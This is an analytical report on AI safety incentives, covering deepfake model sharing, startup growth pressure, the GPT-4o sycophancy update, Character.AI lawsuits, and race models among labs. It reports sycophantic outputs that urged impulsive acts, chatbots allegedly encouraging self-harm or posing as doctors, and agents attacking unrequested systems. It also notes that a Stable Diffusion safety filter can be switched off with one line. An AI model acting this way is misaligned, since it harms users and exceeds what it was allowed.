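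People who publish models often know they are giving up control of them. Kang, Lin and Hwang (2026) interviewed 19 people in the United States who adapt and share image models, nearly all as a hobby, for *Policy or Community?*. Twelve agreed that platforms must ban models capable of serious harm. But participants described their own models as "out of control" after release, and they learned of misuse only if somebody told them. One said he tried to build models safely, but that "users should be responsible how they use it".

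That division of responsibility is partly fair, since a hobbyist can't supervise strangers. But these creators knew before publishing that they couldn't intervene afterwards, which is a reason to do more testing first. Some did try, including one woman who tested other people's models before building on them because she had come across harmful ones. Others couldn't reliably tell whether the model they had started from was safe. One man said that "ethics are boring" and that audiences wanted offensive images. These nineteen interviews, like the eleven with deepfake volunteers, can't show how common any of these attitudes is.

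Each adapted model can also spread widely. Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, found almost 35,000 downloadable deepfake models, with nearly 15 million downloads in total. Of more than 2,000 examined closely, 96% targeted women. In May 2025 Civitai, the main site for such models, banned models that imitate real people. Users then organised to save more than 5,000 of them and upload them to Hugging Face.

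### How much the original developer's choices matter

The developer of the original model has considerable influence over what happens after release. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, compared ten popular families of open-weight video models. On Civitai and a site that archives its models, Alibaba's Wan 2.x accounted for 62% of search results for sexually explicit models but only 41% of the other results. They used explicit material in general as a proxy for abuse because they couldn't tell from a search count whether the person in a video had consented.

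Their best comparison concerns image models. Stability AI released the first versions of Stable Diffusion in 2022 after training them on loosely filtered internet data that included pornography. For version 2.0, released that November, it filtered out adult material. Its next major model, SDXL, appears to have gone back to training on such material. Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai for models that users had adapted from each:

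| Model | Adapted models tagged as explicit | Explicit models for each non-explicit one |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | 37,075 | 0.49 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | 186 | 0.20 |
| SDXL | 19,015 | 0.69 |

Much of the fall from 37,075 to 186 explicit models happened because few people adapted version 2 for any purpose, so the fall overstates how well filtering worked. The ratios imply only about 900 non-explicit adaptations of version 2, against some 76,000 of version 1. The share of explicit models is a fairer measure, and it fell by roughly half, from 33% to 17%. Even this share doesn't isolate the effect of filtering, because the versions differed in other ways and some people avoided version 2 because it was bad at explicit images.

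The comparison also shows why the first release matters so much. Stability AI could make its second model safer, but people who wanted explicit images could keep using version 1. Ding and Suresh (2025), in *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem*, count more than 200 "nudifier" services that are built on open models and let people with no technical skill make fake nudes within minutes.

Kamachee and colleagues argue that filtering a new model can help even while old ones remain available, because many abusers are teenagers with little skill who may give up when a tool takes effort. Developers might object that the old models make filtering pointless, which the paper calls the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument. In response, the paper cites research on film and music piracy, in which removing links to pirated copies from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%. The analogy is reasonable but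 imperfect, because people who can't find a pirated film can buy it, whereas there is no legal version of a fake nude of a classmate. Old models also become less attractive as newer ones produce better pictures, so safeguards on the newest models should matter more each year.

Keeping weights private doesn't guarantee safety. In the winter of 2025–26, people used the image editor in Grok, a closed model from xAI, to produce as many as 7,751 sexualised images in an hour. But unlike a developer that has released its weights, xAI could still change what the model would do for all its users.

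### Scrutiny and repair

Outsiders can help repair open code as well as inspect it. In *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, Steinberger accepts that no agent with tools and passwords is "safe by default" but argues that publishing the code made OpenClaw safer faster. VirusTotal, a malware-checking service, now scans the project's shared skills, and the Chinese company Tencent has assigned full-time maintainers to security and stability. These are real improvements, but Steinberger has an obvious interest in the argument, and nobody has compared OpenClaw's repairs with those of a similar closed agent.

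Public scrutiny also takes up maintainers' time, and a small team may miss serious warnings among hundreds of worthless ones. Curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying for bug reports in January 2026 after a flood of reports that sounded technical but described nothing an attacker could exploit. Steinberger mentions this to explain why OpenClaw also received so many reports.

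Repairs also help only the people who install them. SecurityWeek warned that password-stealing malware could still take the keys to paid AI services from any copy of OpenClaw from before February 2026. Most OpenClaw owners want a safer agent, so they have a reason to update. But somebody who uses an image model to make abusive pictures will keep the old version because it lacks the new safeguards.

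In March 2022, LAION released LAION-5B, a public collection of links to images and their captions, which developers used to train Stable Diffusion and other models. Because the collection was public, an outside researcher could examine it, and in December 2023 he reported that it included child sexual abuse material. If a company had collected the same images privately, outsiders might never have checked them. LAION published a cleaned version in August 2024, but this did not change the models already trained on the original, and people still commonly use those models.

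Kamachee and colleagues recommend that developers do more before publishing weights, starting with better filtering of training data. They don't conclude that developers should stop publishing them, partly because open models allow independent safety research. Developers can also train a model to lose a harmful ability, and one experimental method resisted up to 2,500 steps of retraining on explicit images. A separate filter attached to the model is much weaker, since a user can turn off the one in Stable Diffusion by changing one line of code.

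Tests need to cover what a model will do after somebody retrains it, because typing requests into the finished model only shows how it behaves as published. None of the ten video developers' technical reports mentioned testing for explicit content after retraining or a staged release that began with a hosted version, though some developers may have taken these precautions without reporting them. Staged release is harder for small teams that can't afford to host a model, but a hobbyist can still give the weights to two or three trusted people before publishing and ask them to try to misuse the model.

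## Growth pressure in startups and fast-growing companies

A startup can lose much more than a hobbyist by holding back a model for a month to test it, because its investors expect fast growth and its money may run out before it makes a profit. Even if its founders care about safety as much as anyone, a company that has promised growth checks its user numbers every day and may hear about harm only when somebody complains.

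### Why investors want very large successes

A venture capital fund buys shares in many young companies, knowing that most will fail. Suppose a fund invests $5 million in each of 20 startups for a tenth of the shares, and 19 fail. The survivor must be worth $3 billion for the fund to triple its money. A startup that becomes a sound business worth $50 million only returns the fund's $5 million, which does nothing to make up for the failures.

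A startup might have to choose between a careful plan with an even chance of making it worth $100 million and a fast plan with a 5% chance of making it worth $3 billion. On average the careful plan is worth $50 million and the fast one $150 million, so a fund that invests in many such startups will want the fast plan, even though it fails 19 times in 20. A founder has only one company and might reasonably prefer the careful plan, but will probably find it harder to fund.

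The fund gives little weight to harm to outsiders because shareholders can normally lose no more than they paid for their shares. It loses the same amount whether a startup fails because nobody wanted its product or goes bankrupt after hurting thousands of people.

Founders turn expectations of growth into targets. In his 2012 essay *Startup = Growth*, Paul Graham, a co-founder of the startup investor Y Combinator, called 5% to 7% a week a good growth rate. A company whose user base grows by 5% a week has about 12.6 times as many users after a year. If growth stops for six weeks while the company tests its product, it ends the year with only 9.4 times as many, a quarter fewer than it would have had. Few safety tests would stop all growth, so this overstates the usual loss, but it explains why a short delay can look like a large setback to people at a startup.

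Growth targets also influence what gets tested. A team with a launch four weeks away can't run a three-month study, so it probably won't look for slow harms such as emotional dependence. It can easily measure engagement, meaning how long people stay and whether they come back the next day, and get results within days. But a harm can look like a success by these measures, because a teenager who can't stop talking to a chatbot resembles an ideal customer. Time pressure isn't limited to startups, and developers at IBM have reported it too.

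### When a company can't pay for the harm it causes

A person or company is "judgment-proof" if it can't pay the full damages a court might order. The economist Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that such parties have too little reason to take care or to buy liability insurance, because they will never have to pay in full for the worst outcomes.

Suppose a company would earn $50 million from releasing a system if all goes well, but there is a 2% chance of an accident that would destroy the company, which is worth $200 million, and cost other people $5 billion. The company's expected gain is $45 million (0.98 × $50 million − 0.02 × $200 million). Including other people's losses, the release has an expected cost to society of $55 million (0.98 × $50 million − 0.02 × $5,200 million = −$55 million).

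Letting the victims sue doesn't change the company's decision. They can demand $5 billion, but the company can lose only what it has, and the calculation already includes that. The same formula gives these results for other levels of risk:

| Chance of an accident | Company's expected result | Society's expected result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | gain of $48.75 million | gain of $23.75 million |
| 2% | gain of $45 million | loss of $55 million |
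| 10% | gain of $25 million | loss of $475 million |
| 20% | nothing | loss of $1 billion |

The company would accept any risk below 20%, even though society should refuse any risk above about 1%. The company would also spend too little on precautions. If $10 million of extra testing and repairs would cut the risk from 2% to 0.5%, the reduction would be worth $78.75 million to society but only $3.75 million to the company, which would rationally refuse to pay for it.

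Compulsory insurance could in principle solve the problem. An insurer covering the full $5 billion would have to charge at least $100 million at a 2% risk but only $25 million at 0.5%. The company would then pay for the precautions, because it could make $13.75 million with them and would lose $55 million without them. This works only if the insurer can estimate the risk and check the precautions, which is hard when nobody has much experience of a system failing.

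The example also leaves out what users gain. If the system were worth another $60 million to them when all went well, releasing it at a 2% risk would be barely worthwhile for society. The model covers only the financial incentive, while real founders also have consciences and reputations. Decent people often resist financial incentives, but they find it harder when they believe an accident is very unlikely, as enthusiasts tend to.

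### The GPT-4o update

By April 2025, OpenAI was no longer a small startup, with 500 million people using ChatGPT each week, but it was still growing fast and changing the product often. On 24 and 25 April it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made the chatbot sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines sycophancy in AI as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. As well as flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts, according to the longer of OpenAI's two post-mortems, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

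Part of the cause was a change in training. In this kind of training, a model writes answers, several "reward signals" score them, and high-scoring answers become more likely. OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This was sensible, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to reward answers that agree with them. OpenAI thinks this signal and several other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

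Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but small effects can add up. Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 1 point more than a flattering one, and each of three changes adds 0.4 points to the flattering answer. The candid answer stays ahead with any one or two of the changes, but all three together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.2 points. Only a test of the combined model would reveal the problem.

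OpenAI tested the combined model before launch, but no test measured sycophancy, even though staff had discussed the risk for some time and the company was already researching emotional reliance. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. Tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good. People also seemed to like the model in an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions and use with everyone else's.

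Some of the expert testers who tried the model by hand said it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether a few people's impressions justified holding back an update with good results. It released the update because users had liked the model, and later wrote that "this was the wrong call".

By Sunday 27 April, two days after the rollout finished, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It could make these changes because it ran the model on its own servers.

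OpenAI then promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including deception and personality, as possible reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give its testers' impressions more weight, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even subtle changes along with their known faults. The change in launch criteria is more important than the sycophancy tests, because the next fault will probably be one that nobody has a test for.

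In its shorter post-mortem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The two accounts show that evidence of users' approval outweighed the testers' doubts, but they can't establish that growth pressure caused the decision, because neither mentions a growth target, a launch date or a rival. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that people who got the new version in the A/B test were also more likely to come back each day, which any growing company would welcome.

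Average approval is especially bad at revealing rare harms. An update that pleases most people but seriously harms one user in 10,000 would still get an excellent score, even though that is about 50,000 of ChatGPT's 500 million users.

### Character.AI

Character.AI is an app where people talk to chatbots that play characters, from cartoon heroes to therapists. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had built an earlier chatbot at Google and wanted to release it to the public. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that Google refused, at least once because the chatbot didn't meet its standards for safety and fairness. The two left in 2021 to start Character.AI. In a 2023 conversation with the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), the startup's lead investor, Shazeer said that large companies faced "too much brand risk" to launch anything fun.

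That year, investors led by a16z put $150 million into Character.AI at a valuation of $1 billion, according to *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026). If the valuation included the new money, they bought about 15% of the company, and it would have had to be worth $3 billion for them to triple their investment. But the app was expensive to run. The company spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025, while its revenue from all sources never exceeded $5.3 million a month. These figures come from the chief executive's court declaration, which 404 Media first reported and Bot Mutiny cited in *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026).

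By March 2025, people in the United States had opened more than 21.6 million Character.AI accounts, and 2.1 million of those gave an age under 18. The figures are from company records cited by Kentucky's attorney general, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The true number of children was probably higher, since the app relied for years on the age people typed in.

In August 2024 Google hired the founders back and licensed the company's technology instead of buying the company. McKim (2026), in *What this bankruptcy says about AI startups*, calls this a unique route to an acquisition. Press reports put the payment at about $2.7 billion and said it bought out investors at roughly two and a half times the 2023 share price. The first lawsuit over a death followed two months later. So the early investors made their profit before most of the legal costs arrived, and a much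 smaller company was left running the app.

The suit concerned Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida who had died by suicide that February. It alleged that a chatbot drew him into an emotionally dependent and sexually exploitative relationship and encouraged his suicidal thoughts. Other families brought similar suits. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the Florida case proceed, but at that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle the Setzer case and several others in January 2026, so no court has decided whether the chatbot caused his death.

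Character.AI ended open-ended chats for users under 18 in November 2025, about three years after the app opened to the public. The restriction was substantial, and no court had ordered it. State attorneys general object that the restriction works only when the company correctly identifies a user as a minor, that children can get around it and that it doesn't cover a feature called Stories. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) adds that a future owner could reverse it.

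Kentucky sued Character.AI and its founders on 8 January 2026. In a newer filing, the state alleges that the company's chatbots sometimes told users to cut, starve or kill themselves (Horwitz, 2026, *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*). The chats date from 2025, and the company has since added safety measures. A reporter couldn't get the app to repeat the behaviour (Oberoi, 2026, *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*), though one person's attempts would easily miss something rare. In May, Pennsylvania's medical board alleged that a chatbot character had posed as a licensed doctor. Several states investigated and reported potential violations of consumer protection and privacy law, which are prosecutors' conclusions rather than a court's.

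Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. KSL's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million* reports that it listed both its assets and its liabilities at between $50 million and $100 million. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. The company's filings also describe a business that would have been unsustainable even without the lawsuits. In August it was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

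In early December, Smirks and Pangs won the auction for the app with a bid of just over $32 million, and Disney won a licence to some of the technology for $20 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The court is due to consider both sales on 7 and 8 December. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reports that Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, is backing Smirks and Pangs, and that 42 attorneys general had moved to block the sale over children's data. The company has since said that no accounts or data of under-18 users will go to the buyer, but it can exclude only the users it has identified as under 18.

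The attorneys general had also asked for nine conditions, including proper age checks and limits on minors' chats. Rijo (2026) found in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* that a draft sale contract in November contained none of them. The company says in a press release that the buyer is committed to its safety standards, but the buyer could drop that commitment more easily than a condition in a court order.

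Character.AI resembles Shavell's judgment-proof company in some ways. According to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), it sought to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, so that buyers wouldn't inherit them. Anyone with an unpaid claim would then have to share the proceeds, about $52 million, with the other creditors. The problem was less severe for the families who had already sued, because Google was also a defendant and can afford to pay. The filings don't prove that the founders took more risk because the company had little to lose. Shazeer's remark about brand risk is better evidence, because he was explaining why he preferred to work at a company with less to protect.

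### Whether growth pays for safety

Companies often answer that growth pays for safety work, which is partly true. OpenAI could afford expert testers, large trials and engineers who restored an old model within days, and few ten-person startups could. A company with no revenue also can't hire many people to respond to reports of harm.

Growth exposes more people to any harm a product causes. If a product's users increase tenfold, the company must cut the rate of harm by 90% to keep the number of victims the same. Safety work also tends to come after the growth that pays for it. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users before its launch tests covered sycophancy, and Character.AI had millions of young users before it removed open-ended chats. A big audience doesn't guarantee spare money either. In the first eight months of 2026, Character.AI spent $56.1 million on computing and $19.7 million on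 pay and benefits for its entire staff, and many employees left because they doubted the company would survive.

Large, established companies also release harmful products. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, and a congressional committee later found that Boeing had been under great financial pressure to compete with Airbus. In August 2026, Meta settled claims by American states over teenagers' use of social media. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight states then sued OpenAI in October, making many of the same accusations. Neither a settlement nor a new complaint proves the claims.

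Shavell's argument helps explain why. In the earlier example, a company rich enough to pay the whole $5 billion would expect to lose at least $51 million from the release, so it would hold the system back. That fits Google's caution about its early chatbot. But if the rich company expected victims to recover less than about half of their losses, because causes are hard to prove or cases settle cheaply, it would release the system too. Rivalry between AI laboratories can also make them less cautious, since those that hold back start to lose market share.

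The best measurements come from other industries. Judson Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) studied a Texas rule that made it harder for oil and gas producers to escape cleanup costs through bankruptcy. Small firms' environmental results improved substantially, and most of the production they lost moved to larger firms with better records. Pat Akey and Ian Appel's *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021) studied a US Supreme Court decision that gave parent companies more protection from their subsidiaries' cleanup costs. Toxic emissions from the affected subsidiaries rose by 5% to 9%, apparently because they invested less in controlling pollution.

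Both studies support the judgment-proof argument with evidence of how real firms behave, and the Texas result suggests that small firms are the most affected. Neither tests the effect of venture funding, because small oil producers aren't trying to grow a hundredfold. The subsidiaries in the pollution study could belong to very large corporate groups, so what a company's owners stand to lose may matter more than its age or size.

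No study seems to have settled whether AI startups cause more harm than established firms with similar products. Counting lawsuits wouldn't settle the question, because well-known and rich companies are more likely to be sued. Researchers would need the number of harms per million users of comparable systems, which companies rarely publish. They would also have to decide how to classify Character.AI, a startup whose founders came from Google and later returned. It might be easier to follow individual companies over time and see whether they cut back on testing when their money is running out or a funding round is close.

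## Competition among developers who want to make AI safe

Concern about safety, as well as money, can make AI companies hurry. Some founders of the leading companies started building AI partly because they already feared it. They argued that powerful AI was inevitable and that whoever led the field would have a lot of influence over how safe it turned out to be. They reasoned that careful people would use that influence better than careless ones, so careful people should try to lead.

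This argument leaves out how a new company affects its competitors. A careful company that joins a race may set a good example, but it also gives the others one more rival to beat.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

In May 2015, several months before OpenAI launched, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI. If so, he thought, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". The email became public years later, when Musk sued OpenAI. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI wrote that arguing for safety wasn't enough and that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI to have any effect. It also saw the danger of a race, so it promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first, and to help it instead.

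In 2021 a group of OpenAI's researchers left and founded Anthropic, which they said would put safety first. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the plan was to build AI carefully, publish safety techniques that others could copy, and push rivals to match Anthropic's standards. He calls this a "Race to the Top". Anthropic was founded partly out of distrust of OpenAI, just as OpenAI had been founded partly out of distrust of Google. Each group of founders had reasons for its distrust, but each new company added another competitor.

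Anthropic and OpenAI both now say that AI development is moving dangerously fast, but neither has concluded that it should stop competing. In January 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called humanity's passage to powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable" in *The Adolescence of Technology*. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he wanted companies to slow down, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. But he still argued that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments. OpenAI's Sam Altman told the UN Security Council that "we have a choice in front of us", and his company welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements.

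### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model in which *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. It chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

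A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. Teams don't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1. A large µ means skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Suppose µ and *e* are both 1, and two teams compete when neither knows its own capability or its rival's. Both start with a safety level of 0.8. If one team drops to 0.79, its chance of winning rises from 50% to about 51%. Winning is worth about 0.8 to it, so the extra chance adds about 0.008 to its expected payoff. The drop also makes disaster one percentage point more likely in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The team therefore gains by cutting safety, and so does its rival. They keep cutting until both reach 0.5, where the gain and the loss are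 equal and the chance of disaster is 50%.

Each team still wins half the time, as it would if both had stayed at complete safety, but half of the wins now end in disaster. In general, teams that know nothing about anyone's capability choose a safety level of µ/(*en*), or complete safety if that is 1 or more.

More knowledge makes the race more dangerous. Suppose both teams know that one has a capability of 0.7 and the other 0.4. The stronger team can afford a safety level of only 0.3, because at any higher level the weaker team could win by dropping its precautions. The gap between two teams averages one third, so the average risk of disaster is 67%. If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of half that capability, and the average risk is again 67%. The model's formulas give these risks of disaster when µ is 1:

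| Teams and enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity between teams always reduces the risk. Adding teams usually increases it, but can reduce it when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. For example, when the importance of skill (µ) is 6 and enmity (*e*) is 0.5, the risk is about 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Only weak teams cut corners on safety in that case, and a weak team seldom beats four others.

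Armstrong and colleagues gave every team the same motives, so they did not model an unusually careful newcomer, but we can make a rough estimate from their scoring rule. Suppose a third team joins the two that settled on 0.5, refuses to take any risk, and doesn't change how the others behave. It wins only about one race in 24, and the risk of disaster falls from 50% to 48%. With a head start of 0.5 in capability, it wins as often as each of the others, and the risk falls to 33%. If competition makes it less careful until it behaves like the others, the risk with three teams is 67%. The case for a careful newcomer therefore depends on it getting ahead and staying careful.

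The model doesn't include timing, so it can't show whether a newcomer makes powerful AI arrive sooner. Teams can't share safety research with each other, which is a large part of what Anthropic says it does. There are no customers, courts or governments, and harm to the public counts only as much as the teams care about avoiding a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues also note that real teams would have uncertain information and would dislike some rivals more than others. The percentages are not forecasts, but the model does show how teams that all want to avoid a disaster can still make one likely.

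### When competitors can cooperate

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, then at OpenAI, questioned whether AI development is this kind of race in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They noted that it may have no finish line, only a continuing effort to stay ahead, and that being first may not be an advantage, because later companies can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. Their analysis covers the more pessimistic cases, in which being first does matter.

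In those cases, they argued, five conditions make cooperation more likely. The companies trust one another, and they all gain a lot if everyone is careful. A company that is careful alone loses little, and one that is careless while the others are careful gains little. The companies also all lose a lot if none of them is careful.

Suppose two companies each decide whether to spend six months on safety tests or rush to release. Each gets a payoff of 6 if both test and 2 if both rush. If only one rushes, it gets 8 and the other gets 0. Each company then does better by rushing, even if it trusts its rival to test. But if a company that rushes alone gets only 5, perhaps because customers avoid untested systems, testing is the better choice for a company that thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to test. If the company that tests alone also gets 1 instead of 0, that threshold falls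 to one-half.

Askell and colleagues recommended joint research, more outside oversight, rewards for meeting safety standards, and correcting false beliefs about AI development. Correcting false beliefs may take the fewest resources. Companies that wrongly think a rival is about to overtake them will cut corners on safety needlessly, an example of what Merton called a self-fulfilling prophecy. Askell and colleagues similarly warned that treating companies as if they cared only about profit can be self-fulfilling.

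### Whether safety-minded people should leave

In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published an appeal titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He thinks careful people have already had their chance to change the race from inside the companies. He wrote that each American company believes it must get there first because only it will use AI morally, and that people say the same about the United States and China. He rejects both claims because he thinks no country or company is ready to build such systems safely.

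He also doubts that safety teams are slowing the race enough, since their work sometimes conflicts with the company's aim of making the next model easier to ship. This objection is serious because if safety research halves the risk from each model but lets a company release models three times as fast, the total risk goes up.

Bengio admits that for years he believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. He quotes Jacob Coxon, who had recently resigned from Anthropic, on colleagues who had "accepted that the whole race is happening" and just tried to make their own part of it safe. Bengio himself founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build AI that is safe by design, and he asks his readers to join that kind of effort. LawZero has no shareholders to satisfy, but it also depends on the hope that careful people can build something better.

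Amodei makes the strongest case for staying. He says that Anthropic's published safety research is useful to other companies, and that its accounts of AI's risks help the public and governments oversee the industry. He also says that competition for staff spreads good practices. When recruits join Anthropic because of a particular policy, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies "almost without fail" become more interested in it. Bengio himself grants that people inside have far more information and resources than the public does.

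A company's safety standards can spread through the industry without any developer slowing down. In June 2026, Anthropic called for mandatory testing of advanced models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*. In September, six AI companies and President Trump signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, says the accord recommends steps similar to the company's own decision to let outside evaluators work inside it. But Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

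Whether a safety researcher should leave an AI company depends partly on who would take the job next. If the replacement would be just as good, leaving does little harm and adds a skilled critic outside the company. If the company would leave the post empty, it may release less safe models just as soon. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to keep working on AI companies' safety from outside, at METR, an independent organisation that evaluates their systems. He wrote in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety.

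Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Outsiders can rely on that promise only if they know what evidence would make the company stop.

### How to tell whether a careful company helps

Amodei says he planned for Anthropic to make the overall risk from AI lower than it would have been without the company. Nobody can observe a world without Anthropic, but researchers could test parts of this claim.

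Researchers could test whether a careful company speeds up the race by looking at what its rivals do in the weeks after it releases a model. If rivals regularly bring launches forward, shorten tests or raise spending, the company is probably adding to the pressure. Internal schedules and emails would be better evidence than public launch dates, which companies often keep vague. It would also help to know how much of the company's money and talent would have gone into AI anyway.

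Researchers could test whether Anthropic's standards spread by comparing the practices it adopted with equally sensible ones it didn't. If rivals mostly take up the practices Anthropic adopted, its example probably matters. The researchers would have to allow for accidents and new laws, which can push every company in the same direction. Amodei's story about recruits is plausible, but he has an interest in people believing it, and a rival that asks about a policy may never adopt it.

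Anthropic had a working chatbot in the summer of 2022 and held it back, partly because it feared starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the race started anyway. This suggests that a small company can't do much to prevent a race by waiting, but it doesn't show what would happen if the leading company waited.

Even with good measurements, developers would face a trade-off between speed and standards. Suppose every extra year of preparation lowers the chance of a catastrophe by two percentage points. A company that makes powerful AI arrive 18 months sooner adds three points to that chance, so its research and example have to remove more than three to reduce the overall risk. Amodei acknowledges this conflict, writing that a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

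### Agreeing to slow down

In the race model, an agreement to maintain complete safety would remove the risk of disaster without changing anyone's chance of winning. Real companies that made such an agreement might be breaking the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms to competition of most agreements between competitors, but they condemn a few kinds without considering any justification. According to Lawfare, a legal publication, these include agreements to limit output, and a joint pause with detailed rules about when companies may release products could look like one.

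Amodei raised this problem on 12 September 2026, when he called for companies to coordinate. He wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

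On 18 September four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, which gives subscribers less for their money. They want triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement. Their complaint, *Buist v. Anthropic PBC*, relies on executives' public statements and press reports rather than leaked documents. The plaintiffs cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk. They do not claim that the safety fears are fake, and they do not object to a company slowing down by itself.

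If asking whether a safety agreement is legal became evidence of a conspiracy, companies would learn not to ask. However, public support for going slower is not an agreement to do so, and the plaintiffs still have to prove that an agreement existed.

There are good reasons to be suspicious of such agreements. Amodei wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", a benefit that cartels also offer their members. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would grant one to such powerful companies. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding because, it argued, low bids would lead to dangerous buildings.

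Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance from regulators. A company can already ask the Justice Department for a "business review letter", which states whether the department intends to challenge a plan. One expert wanted these replies to be prompt. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing routes leave companies more room for joint safety work than people might assume from the debate over an exemption. These routes seem the most sensible place to start, because regulators could approve shared tests or incident reports without approving a joint delay. A law that set the same limits for every developer would make a private agreement unnecessary, but Trump has rejected calls for regulation, and Bengio doubts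 that governments will act in time.

A company that slows down alone may lose its place, but the risk depends on how far ahead it is. In the race model, when every team knows the others' capabilities, a leader with a larger lead can take more safety precautions and still stay ahead. Askell and colleagues cite the same result for races without a finish line. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, wrote that Anthropic was winning when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. If so, Anthropic could slow down with less risk than any of its rivals, and it wouldn't need a waiver to do so.

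## Divided responsibility and falling standards inside organisations

Most people who work on an AI product never decide whether to release it. They train one model, write one tool or test one feature, and somebody else puts the pieces together. Large systems couldn't exist without this division of labour, but dozens of careful people can miss a hazard if each reasonably thinks someone else is checking for it.

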